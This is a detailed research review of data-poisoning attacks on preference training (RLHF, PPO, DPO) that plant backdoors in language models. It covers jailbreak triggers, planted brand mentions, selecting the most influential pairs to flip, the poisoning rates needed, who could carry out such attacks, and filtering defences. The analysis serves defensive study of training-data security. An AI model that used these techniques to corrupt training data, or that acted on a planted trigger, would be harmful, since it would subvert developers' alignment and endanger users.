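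Rando and Tramèr drew the opposite conclusion from their second pass of PPO. Two passes at 3% include more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, but the backdoor was weaker, so they suggest that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts. Another possible explanation is that the reward model trained on 3% poison gave the language model a less consistent signal, since it still ranked 38.2% of triggered pairs correctly, against 28.2% at 5%. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varies the amount of clean preference data while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed.

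The percentages show how much poison particular attacks needed, not the minimum possible, and some of those attacks chose their pairs at random. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of label flips that can steer a reward model to a chosen target, and offers a way to reduce the number of flips existing attacks need. A developer who filters a dataset down to 1% poison therefore can't treat the 5% figure as proof that the dataset is safe, particularly if the filter removed the crudest poison first.

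### Why the poison weakens between the two models

For an attack to succeed, the reward model only has to score a harmful response above a harmless one when given both, but the language model has to write the harmful response itself. PPO and best-of-N reward only text that the language model produced, which the attacker neither writes nor labels. Rando and Tramèr therefore expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

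The relation between reward and probability that DPO relies on also shows how much the starting point matters for PPO. With q as the fine-tuned model and p as the final one, it gives, for two responses A and B to the same prompt,

p(A) / p(B) = (q(A) / q(B)) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The final odds of A over B are the original odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. If β is 0.3 and a poisoned reward model scores compliance with a harmful request 1 point above refusal, the factor is about 28. A model that originally complied once in 20 times would then comply about 60% of the time, but one that complied once in 1,000 times would reach only about 3%. The second model would need a reward difference of 3 points to reach 96%. More poison can produce this larger difference, since Rando and Tramèr found that reward models misjudged triggered pairs by wider margins as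 the poisoning rate rose.

The formula assumes that training runs all the way to the optimum, but PPO learns from a limited number of sampled responses, which makes rare behaviour even harder to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr assumed that PPO reuses the prompts from the preference data, so the poisoning rate also determines how often the trigger appears during PPO. Suppose, for illustration, that the model complies with one in 1,000 triggered prompts. With 212 triggered prompts and one response to each, it would most likely never comply during a whole pass, and the reward model would have no harmful response to reward by mistake. With 2,100 triggered prompts, it would comply about twice. Rando and Tramèr also think that extra poisoned prompts help PPO find the harmful behaviour, which would explain why a second pass helped.

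Best-of-N is limited in the same way, because the reward model can only select from the responses the model generates. If 5.3% of a model's responses contain the planted opinion, a batch of 32 has about an 83% chance of including at least one such response, assuming the rate is the same for every prompt. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 3%. The failed attack on Shell fits this pattern.

It also helps explain why RankPoison succeeded. A language model's answers already vary in length, so PPO always has some longer ones to reinforce. Wang and colleagues left the supervised fine-tuning data clean and still changed the chatbot's behaviour, although they say an attack is less effective when it reaches the chatbot only through the reward model.

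*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many preference pairs an attacker must inject to impose a chosen behaviour. For RLHF with a penalty on drift, the bounds depend on the strength of the penalty and the gap between the chosen behaviour and the model's original one. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on attacks, interpret this work as showing that an attacker may need to inject many pairs. The proofs assume a simple linear reward function and an attacker who knows the whole training environment and can construct any pair the attack requires. The results support the general picture but don't give a poisoning rate for a real chatbot.

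Rando and Tramèr also hypothesise that RLHF tolerates poison because it already has to tolerate labels from annotators who often disagree. This seems unlikely to be the main reason. Tolerance of bad labels should protect the reward model first, since it is trained directly on them, but poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to corrupt it. Poisoned labels are also more consistent than ordinary disagreement, because every pair that contains the trigger favours the same kind of response.

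Even without a separate reward model, a model can learn a preference without reliably acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers used DPO with 10% poisoned pairs to make two models express hostility to AI whenever the subject came up. Both models learned to assign the attacker's response a higher probability than the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts the Pythia model showed the behaviour only 30% of the time and the Qwen model 7%. The change of prompts may explain part of the difference between training and behaviour, but a response can also become more probable than the alternative and still be too improbable for the model to write. DPO isn't generally the safer method, though. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports attacks on DPO that need only a fraction of the data used in earlier work.

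### Tests on newer models

The four original studies used models that are now several generations old. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating them in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, using Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They again used Anthropic's harmlessness data and a jailbreak trigger, but the trigger was an ordinary sentence instead of an odd word. Unlike Rando and Tramèr, they poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data separately as well as together.

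Corrupting 2% of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data, about 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. PPO with a clean reward model then brought compliance back to almost zero. Poisoning only the reward model's data had almost no effect, even at 5%.

When both datasets were poisoned, the backdoor survived PPO in the larger models. With 5% of the preference pairs poisoned, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) was enough to make Llama-3 8B's answers to triggered prompts measurably more harmful. The smallest Qwen3 model resisted the attack even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned.

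This would be expected if the language model has to produce harmful answers before a corrupted reward model can reinforce them. The poisoned fine-tuning examples supply those answers, and the poisoned reward model stops PPO from training them away. Sanderson and colleagues warn that a developer who tests each stage separately would conclude that both attacks are negligible.

Sanderson and colleagues' result partly conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's earlier one. Rando and Tramèr also had poison in their fine-tuning data, but they say they included it for simplicity and that the attack works without it. The difference may come from the starting models. Sanderson and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of explicit refusals, so it may have complied too rarely for PPO to reinforce compliance. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned theirs on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset, some of which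 are merely the less harmful of two bad answers. Neither study tested this explanation.

The amount of poisoned preference data that a model can withstand therefore depends partly on its fine-tuning data. The preferred responses often double as fine-tuning examples, in which case one poisoned source can contaminate both datasets, so Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the two from different sources.

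It is uncertain how these results scale. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Sanderson and colleagues found that only their smallest model resisted, so there is no sign that larger models are more resistant. But none of the language models that these teams trained with a poisoned reward model had more than 13 billion parameters, and today's leading chatbots also go through long stages of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this training uses no preference labels, so an attacker has none to flip, but they did not test whether it would weaken a backdoor that preference training had already planted.

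## Is direct preference optimisation easier to poison?

With PPO, poisoned data that corrupted the reward model often did not affect the chatbot. DPO has no separate reward model, so it may lack some of that protection. Experiments support this for attackers who can choose which pairs to poison. In the one direct comparison using randomly chosen pairs, DPO and PPO were about equally vulnerable.

### How much each pair counts

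In the DPO loss of Rafailov and colleagues, β log(p / q) takes the place of the reward, where p is again a response's probability under the model in training and q its probability under the starting model. For a pair with winner w and loser l, the margin between the two is

m = β log(p(w) / q(w)) − β log(p(l) / q(l))

and the loss is

loss = −log σ(m)

The margin starts at 0, because p and q are then equal, and rises as training makes the winner more probable relative to the loser. Each training step moves the model's parameters in the direction

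β × σ(−m) × (∇log p(w) − ∇log p(l))

Here ∇log p(w) is the change in the parameters that raises the winner's probability fastest, so the bracketed term moves the model towards the winner and away from the loser. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which works like the slope in the ibuprofen example. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the label were reversed, the weight at that point would be 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight could make the model's output degenerate, so a developer can't reduce the effect of false labels simply by dropping it.

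Pairs also differ in the bracketed term. If the two responses are almost identical, a change to the model that makes one more probable does the same for the other, so the term is close to zero and reversing the label has almost no effect. Other pairs may have large terms that point in unrelated directions, so their effects partly cancel. Falsely labelled pairs do the most damage when their terms are large and point in the same direction.

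The result of DPO also depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows this with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and a tiny model that can make the first response more probable only by making the second less so. With ten comparisons of each pair of responses, DPO gave the best response a probability of 48%. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five of each other pair, that probability fell to 21%, the lowest of the three. The average reward was then 0.90, worse than the 1.0 from choosing at random. All the labels followed the true rewards, so a filter for wrong labels would have removed nothing. Such a stark trade-off is rare in a real language model, which has billions of parameters, but the example suggests that an attacker could do some harm just by adding correctly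 labelled pairs of one kind.

### Choosing the most influential pairs

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested whether an attacker gains by choosing which pairs to poison according to their influence. Like Rando and Tramèr, they poisoned Anthropic's harmlessness data. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They first ran DPO on the clean data and calculated every pair's margin under the resulting model. The largest margins marked the pairs where this model most strongly favoured the response that the human label preferred. They reversed the labels on those pairs and added a trigger to the prompts.

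The log-linear models that Yang and colleagues study help explain why these pairs matter. In such a model, a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. A pair's margin then measures how far the difference between its two responses' features extends in the direction that training has moved the weights. The pairs with the largest margins are the clearest examples of what the model learned from the clean data, and reversing them pushes the weights back most directly.

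The table gives the strength of the backdoor after five passes through the data. Each figure is how much adding the trigger changed the answers' scores from a clean reward model, averaged over 200 test prompts. Higher figures mean a stronger backdoor.

| Model | 0.5% random | 0.5% chosen | 1% chosen | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
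| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, is enough if the attacker selects which pairs to poison, whereas random selection needs 4% to 5%. Their results for Llama 2 support this best. With 0.5% selected poison, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the model's triggered answers at 3.4 out of 5, the same as with 4% random poison and higher than the 2.3 with 0.5% random poison. But the backdoor took several passes over the data to develop, and after two passes the selected pairs had hardly more effect than random ones. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% selected poison had only about half the effect of 4% random poison. On all three models, 1% selected poison roughly matched or exceeded 4% random poison, so 1% is a safer estimate of how much an attacker needs.

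Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried two more elaborate ways of choosing pairs: ranking them by the direction of their gradients and spreading the poison over different kinds of harm. Neither worked better overall than choosing pairs by the simple margin.

In Wenbin Wu's experiment with reward models, by contrast, reversing clear-cut pairs did less damage than reversing close ones. However, Wu measured general accuracy and used no trigger. Reversing clear-cut pairs may do little to impair a model's judgement in general but still be effective at teaching it to prefer harmful answers after a particular phrase.

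The 0.5% figure alone overstates the difference between DPO and PPO. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned a random 10% of pairs and trained one model with PPO and another with DPO, the backdoors were similar. Random poisoning under DPO also required about 5% of the data, the share Rando and Tramèr needed under PPO. DPO's extra risk therefore comes from attackers choosing which pairs to poison. Rando and Tramèr gained little under PPO by selecting the most harmful responses, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage training makes such attacks less efficient. But the two teams ranked pairs differently, and RankPoison's selection method did beat random selection under PPO when the goal was longer answers. Nobody has yet shown that PPO resists well-chosen poison in general.

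Attacks without a trigger were much harder. On Mistral, reversing a chosen 25% of labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%, which amounts to replacing every label with a coin toss. A trigger helps because honest pairs don't contain it, so the poisoned pairs are the only evidence about how to respond when it appears. Poison without a trigger has to outweigh thousands of honest pairs about similar requests.

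To choose the pairs, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a model trained on a clean copy of it. Ideally that model is the one the developer will use, because the influential pairs differ between models. The 0.5% of pairs with the largest margins overlapped by 22% between Mistral and Gemma, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured this overlap but did not test whether pairs chosen with one model would plant a backdoor in another. An attacker who poisons a public dataset doesn't know which models people will train on it, so the 0.5% result assumes better information than that attacker would normally have.

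The choice of pairs also affects how easy the poison is to detect. If an attacker reverses the most clear-cut labels, a defender with a trusted clean model could use the same ranking as the attacker to find those errors first. Most developers don't have such a model, and the filters that Pathmanathan and colleagues tried mostly missed the poison.

### Differences between models

Three models are too few to show how typical these results are. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. They tested eight scenarios and left the supervised fine-tuning data clean. The usual trigger was an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt.

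Four of the scenarios planted a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. For 3% of the pairs in an Anthropic dataset, a language model lightly revised the preferred response to include the mention, so the original label could still look reasonable. The other four scenarios reversed labels on 5% of UltraFeedback to make the model less helpful, less truthful, less honest or worse at following instructions. Fu and colleagues favoured pairs with responses of similar overall quality, so that the false labels would be harder to notice.

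The results for planted names varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5 14B and by less than one point in Yi-1.5 9B. Results also varied between names within a single model. The trigger raised Llama 2 7B's rate of mentioning Trump by 96 points, but Tesla by only 4. The label flips had a more even effect. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points in all 22 models when the trigger was present, but no model's honesty score fell by more than 12. Most models behaved almost normally without the trigger.

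Fu and colleagues describe the effect of model size as mixed, which is true for planted names. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, mentions rose by an average of 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. The larger Yi and Llama 2 models were more resistant than the smaller ones. With label flips, though, the largest model lost more quality on average than the smallest in every family they tested at several sizes. The larger models may have had more quality to lose. A developer can't count on model size as a defence against either attack.

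To see how the dose mattered, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models and two names. They fitted the formula

log f = a × r + b

where f is the share of answers that mention the name and r is the poisoning rate. The formula explained between 71% and 99% of the variation. In the six fits, adding one percentage point of poison multiplied the frequency of mentions by a factor between 1.8 and 6.2.

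Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model dramatically. Their formula supports a more reassuring reading at low poisoning rates. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, a rate of 0.1% would make mentions only about 15% more frequent than with no poison. Cutting the rate from 3% to 1% would reduce mentions from about 4.5% of answers to 0.25%, so a filter that removed two-thirds of the poison would remove nearly all of its effect. However, the formula doesn't hold in every case. For Trump on the same model, it predicts mentions in an impossible 189% of answers at a rate of 3%. It also describes randomly placed poison, and an attacker who kept the most influential pairs in the data could do more with the same amount.

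The choice of trigger mattered far more here than for Rando and Tramèr's reward models. The Tesla attack on Llama 3 8B produced a rise of only 6 points with the usual question as the trigger and 7 with the word "please", but 94 with the phrase "energy saving mode". Phrases that fitted badly with the rest of the prompt tended to work best, but they are also easier for a filter to find.

Finding the trigger in the data may not reveal the whole backdoor. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues added a current year to every prompt. The clean pairs had 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned 3% had 2024 or 2025. The trained Llama 3 8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year up to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It scored 28 and 32 for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. The model had apparently learned a rule about later years instead of two fixed strings. Software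 version numbers produced a similar but weaker effect in Llama. If a defender blocked only the exact triggers found in a dataset, similar triggers could still activate such a backdoor.

### The number of pairs an attacker needs in theory

The bounds that Nika and colleagues derived for injected pairs cover DPO as well as RLHF. They again assume an all-knowing attacker who can construct any pair, and here also a log-linear model. Ignoring rounding, bringing a DPO model close to the attacker's target requires at least

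(λ / ξ) × (d − √ε)² − N

added pairs. Here d is the distance between the parameters of the target and those of the starting model, ε is the error that the attacker will tolerate, N is the number of clean pairs and ξ is a constant of about 0.28. The remaining symbol, λ, is the strength of an extra penalty on changes to the parameters. The formula applies when the tolerance is not too small.

The number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs grows with the square of the distance between the target and the starting model. Nika and colleagues prove that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as this distance increases. This seems to contradict the experiments, but the bound subtracts the number of clean pairs, so for a large dataset it can be negative and therefore uninformative. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that real attackers usually want behaviour far from the original.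 The standard DPO loss also has no λ penalty, and with λ at zero the bound is negative however distant the target is. The theorem therefore identifies one effect that could favour DPO, but it does not show that DPO is safer in practice.

They also calculate how many added pairs are always enough, and for both methods this number grows roughly in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. This number is an upper bound, and a cleverer attack might need fewer pairs, so attackers don't necessarily have to control a fixed share of the data.

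These results cover injected pairs. Nika and colleagues left label flips for future work, and Yang and colleagues (2026) studied them for log-linear DPO. Let G be the length of the clean data's gradient at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly that data would pull the model away from the target. One label flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β, so reaching the target exactly takes at least G / (2β) flips.

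Whether that minimum is achievable depends on how similar the pairs are. Together, 100 flips push at most ten times as hard as the strongest one if their directions are unrelated, but up to 100 times as hard if they all push in the same direction. Repetitive data therefore reduces the number of flips an attack needs, as Wu and colleagues had suggested for their 0.3% result.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that Llama 2 models trained with DPO were more vulnerable to poisoning when β was lower. This is compatible with the formula, in which a lower β reduces the effect of each flip. Lowering β also weakens the pull of the honest pairs, so G falls too, and it lets the model move further from its starting point.

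Yang and colleagues show that finding the smallest successful set of flips is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They propose two approximate methods and test them on Stanford Human Preferences data. In one test they picked seven of 50 labels to reverse, calculated the model that would result and made that model the target. Both methods found those seven labels. A larger test used 401 pairs and ten flips. Every target was reachable by design, so the tests show that an attacker can find the flips needed to reach such a target, but not that a harmful target is reachable. The attacker also has to know the model's features.

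Yang and colleagues show that a flip has the same kind of fixed effect on a linear reward model, so this property is not unique to DPO. For neural networks, the effect of a flip generally changes during training, which makes the calculation harder with either method.

### Learning a preference without acting on it

Most of these experiments measured an attack's success by the trained model's answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also measured how well the models had learned the poisoned pairs in its test of hostility to AI, where 10% of pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was hostile to AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without the hostility. The models were trained for one pass through the data.

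| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs with the hostile response more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same pairs after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Hostile answers to new prompts, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| Hostile answers to new prompts, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

The DPO loss allows this gap because it depends only on the relative change in the two probabilities. Suppose a model gives the hostile response a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the neutral one 1 in 100. If training lowers the neutral response to 1 in a million and leaves the hostile one unchanged, the model now ranks the hostile response above the neutral one, as the attacker wanted. But it is no more likely to write the hostile response than before, and the lost probability has gone to other answers.

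Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, directly raises the probability of the text it trains on. In the same paper, attacks through supervised fine-tuning succeeded on 82% to 100% of test prompts with 2% to 10% of the training data poisoned. Those attacks used other models and mostly other tasks, and the researchers ran each configuration once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Poisoning through DPO doesn't always transfer weakly to new prompts either. Fu and colleagues used a similar training procedure with less poison and planted names in most answers from several models. Their trigger was a fixed phrase and they aimed to insert a single name, which may carry over to new prompts more easily than a general attitude. The Qwen model that learned hostility poorly also improved by 18 points on a helpfulness benchmark after training on the poisoned data, so a developer who looked only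 at that score would have had a reason to keep the dataset.

### When DPO is more exposed

DPO's main weakness is that it trains on whatever text the dataset contains, not only on responses the model writes itself. With clean fine-tuning data, Sanderson and colleagues' attack under PPO had almost no effect, while Fu and colleagues' attacks under DPO often worked. The attacks had different goals, and a brand name is easier to plant than a jailbreak, but the training methods could also have contributed to the difference in results.

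Attacks on DPO are also easier to plan. The dataset is fixed before training starts, so an attacker with a copy of it and a similar model can estimate which pairs will most influence the trained model. Under PPO, the outcome also depends on which responses the model generates during training.

The danger is greatest when the attacker can do this planning and use a trigger, and the developer sets a low β and makes several passes through the data. An attacker who can only poison random pairs gains little from the developer's choice of DPO, and one who wants to change the model's behaviour on every prompt may need to poison an impractically large share of the labels.

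The difference affects how much poison can safely remain after filtering. In the earlier invented example, filtering reduced the poisoning rate from 5% to 1.7%. That is well below the 4% to 5% needed in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments when they poisoned pairs at random, but above the 1% that was enough when they chose the pairs. The same filter could therefore stop an attacker who picks pairs at random but fail against one who ranks them by influence first, if it missed the most influential pairs.

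## Who could poison preference data, and how do researchers judge the risk?

A poisoning rate of 1% is dangerous only if an attacker can corrupt that much of the data. Researchers have considered four kinds of attacker: hired annotators, contributors to public datasets, labelling or training platforms, and users whose ratings feed back into training. These attackers differ in what they can change and how much of the data they can see.

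| Attacker | Prompt | Responses | Label | Sees the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotator | In some projects | No | On assigned pairs | No |
| Contributor to a public dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Labelling or training platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User who rates answers | Yes | Only by steering the model | On their own conversations | No |

Researchers simulated all the attacks in these studies. None of the studies reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning the preference data behind a released model. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor can easily go unnoticed.

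### Hired annotators

In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, the developer's own model writes both responses, so a dishonest annotator can't insert chosen text into them and can only reward the worse one.

The share of the data one annotator controls depends on the size of the workforce. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors. If they had shared the work equally, each would have supplied 2.5% of the comparisons, and two working together would have reached the 5% that Rando and Tramèr's chatbot attack needed. Among 1,000 annotators, the same attack would take 50 people. But one person working full-time could label the roughly 2,100 pairs needed in under three weeks, assuming three minutes per pair. A limit on how many pairs each person can label would therefore do a lot to stop one person from carrying out the attack alone.

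The backdoor also depends on the annotator's control over prompts. Rando and Tramèr suggest that one person could write the prompt and another rank the responses. Anthropic didn't explore this in its 2022 project because a single annotator per prompt gave good results. If the jobs were split, a lone attacker could still add a trigger, but an honest colleague would probably choose the label. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider universal backdoors less practical than other attacks because the annotator has to be able to add triggers to prompts. An annotator who can only change labels can't add a trigger, and the group's own trigger-free attack needed 25% of the labels, a share they call impractical.

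A real annotator could talk to the model during training and look for prompts that draw out the most harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr used stored data, so they could not test this advantage.

### Contributors to public datasets

Someone who contributes to a public dataset can write the prompt, both responses and the label, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did with their injected pairs. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, object that poisoning studies often give the attacker access to the entire preference dataset, which may be unrealistic. This objection applies mainly to a company's private data, because anyone can download a public dataset. An attacker would still have to get poisoned pairs accepted into the public dataset. Researchers who poisoned public preference datasets chose the poisoning rate themselves, so their results don't show what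 share of a dataset an outsider could poison.

Better estimates exist for ordinary web content. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment on image models in which an attacker needed only $60 to poison training data by editing public web content. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. Preference datasets labelled by votes on a website could have a similar weakness, but neither figure covers votes.

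### Platforms

Entezami and Naseh study software that runs RLHF on a customer's data. They report over 8 million downloads for one such open-source library, TRL. In their scenario, tampered software includes a classifier that recognises preference pairs on the attacker's chosen topic. The software reverses the labels on some of these pairs before it trains the reward model. Customers working on other topics get normal results, which makes the tampering harder to notice.

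In the demonstration, the customer wants a model that produces less hate speech. The researchers took 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's data, a quarter of which their classifier flagged as containing hate speech. They reversed the labels on 25% to 100% of the flagged pairs, or about 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. That is a high rate, but a platform could easily reach it. Reversing all the targeted labels lowered the accuracy of two small reward models from 65.7% to 59.1% and from 66.7% to 63.4%. At the lowest rate, accuracy fell by only one or two points. The researchers then used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters, and a clean reward model generally gave the resulting answers lower scores. They report changes in these scores but don't count hateful answers, so the practical harm is hard to judge.

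Filtering before training does nothing against a malicious training platform that reverses the labels after the developer has handed over the filtered data. Comparing the labels with a saved copy would expose the changes, but only if the software reveals the data it actually trained on. The platform could also alter the model without touching the data. The developer therefore has to inspect or replace the software.

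A malicious labelling platform would change the labels before the developer receives them, so the developer can run a filter on the altered labels but has no earlier copy to compare them with. The platform can also spread false labels across many apparently separate annotators, which gets around a limit on each person's contribution.

### Users who rate answers

An ordinary user has the least access, choosing only what to ask and whether to approve the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this access is enough to teach a model false facts. A simulated user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up when the false one appears. Because the model writes the false statement itself, the user doesn't need access to the stored responses.

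The experiments mainly used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. With 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over the truth in 65% of two-option questions, up from 5%.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. On open questions about the invented animal or false financial news, it reverted to its earlier knowledge even when 40% of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. The exception was insecure code, where 60% of the model's programs switched off a security check after training with 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something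 it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

With DPO, they report an effect of 11% on the two-option questions and 5% on open ones. They describe this as comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is far smaller than the effect on the invented animal.

These votes might be easy to filter because they come with hundreds of similar, unusual requests. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial services may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

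### Developers' own checks

Outside researchers know little about how developers vet feedback. Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks for hostile labels and that developers use the same prompts to train the reward model and to run PPO. They say both assumptions hold for the procedure Anthropic described in 2022. That account is four years old and doesn't show what Anthropic or its competitors do today.

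Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about their attack. They also mention OpenAI's April 2025 account of sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please) in GPT-4o as an example of the risks of learning from users, though that case did not involve an attacker. In their position paper, Rando and colleagues accept that complex and secret defences have helped protect users, but warn that secrecy stops outsiders from testing those defences rigorously.

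### Why estimates of the risk differ

Rando and Tramèr concluded that an attacker probably couldn't poison 5% of the preference data, the share their attack needed. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that the threat is larger than people thought, because poisoning 0.5% of the data can plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO if the pairs are carefully chosen. Anwar and colleagues call poisoning attacks on language models highly plausible and "critically underresearched".

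These positions conflict less than they seem to. Anwar and colleagues are discussing all training data, most of which comes from the internet or from crowd workers. They accept that RLHF resists poisoning better than supervised instruction tuning, but they worry more about a successful attack on RLHF because it could unlock any harmful behaviour instead of a single one. The two positions also share an author, since Javier Rando co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tramèr.

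The 0.5% and 5% figures also apply to different attackers. A training platform has the whole dataset and can train the clean model needed to find the most influential pairs. Someone who poisons a public dataset has the data but not the developer's model. Hired annotators and users see only their own small part of the data, so the 4% to 5% needed with random pairs is a better guide for them.

Rando and Tramèr's assumptions make their attack easier than it might be in practice. If a developer ran PPO on fresh prompts, none would contain the trigger, so the language model would get no reward for harmful answers to triggered prompts. This might stop the backdoor even if nobody found the poisoned data, but it would not stop an attack that has no trigger.

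Checking labels also raises the share of labels an attacker must poison. The checker from the earlier example catches 75% of poisoned labels and wrongly flags 25% of honest ones. An attacker would have to poison about 14% of the labels to leave a poisoning rate of 5% after this filtering.

### The share or the number of poisoned pairs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, provides the best evidence that an attack needs a fixed number of examples, however large the dataset. Its main experiments concerned pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models more text. To the training text they added 100, 250 or 500 documents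 that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to make the backdoor work, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 made up only 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the documents' smaller share of the training text.

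Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B gave the same pattern, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. A likely reason is that the clean examples did not contain the trigger. Model size can't explain the pattern, because the model was the same throughout.

The study did not cover preference training, but Hillel and colleagues tested it and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples of false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, against 34% without poison. They suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the poison because it mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions. But this was a multiple-choice test of a small model, and Rando and Tramèr's results with PPO suggested that the share of poisoned examples mattered instead.

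In a large dataset, an attacker who needs a fixed share of the pairs must control far more of them than one who needs a fixed number. A 5% share of a million pairs is 50,000. If the 2,100 pairs from Rando and Tramèr's experiment were enough at any scale, the attacker would need only about 0.2%.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs, filtering also becomes less efficient as the dataset grows. Suppose that 250 poisoned pairs were enough, as 250 documents were in pretraining, and that a filter catches 90% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. In a dataset of 40,000 pairs, about one in ten flagged pairs would be poisoned. In a dataset of a million, the filter would remove 225 poisoned pairs and almost 50,000 honest ones, so only about one in 220 flagged pairs would be poisoned.

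### Poisoning several stages

Under PPO, the attack that Sanderson and colleagues tested worked only when they poisoned both the fine-tuning data and the preference data. With DPO, poisoning the preference data can be enough, but poisoning both stages still helped the attacker. These are their results for Qwen3 1.7B:

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned | Harmful answers to triggered prompts |
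|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat 0.5% of the refusal examples plus 1% of the preference pairs as the same amount of poison as 1.5% of the preference pairs, but the two datasets differ in size. Half a per cent of the 4,500 refusal examples is about 22, and 1% of Anthropic's harmlessness data is about 425 pairs. If they used that whole dataset, the combined attack needed about 450 poisoned items, against about 640 for the attack on preference data alone. By this count, splitting the poison between the datasets helps the attacker even more than they suggest.

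These attacks used the same trigger at both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also gave Llama 3 8B a different trigger at each stage, as two independent attackers might. After DPO, the trigger from the preference data lowered the average score of the model's answers from 1.14 to −5.23, while the trigger from the fine-tuning data lowered it only to 0.44. Using both triggers together had about the same effect as using the preference trigger alone. The main danger is therefore a single attacker or coordinated group that can poison the data at both stages. A training platform could do this, and so could someone who poisons a public dataset that developers use for both.

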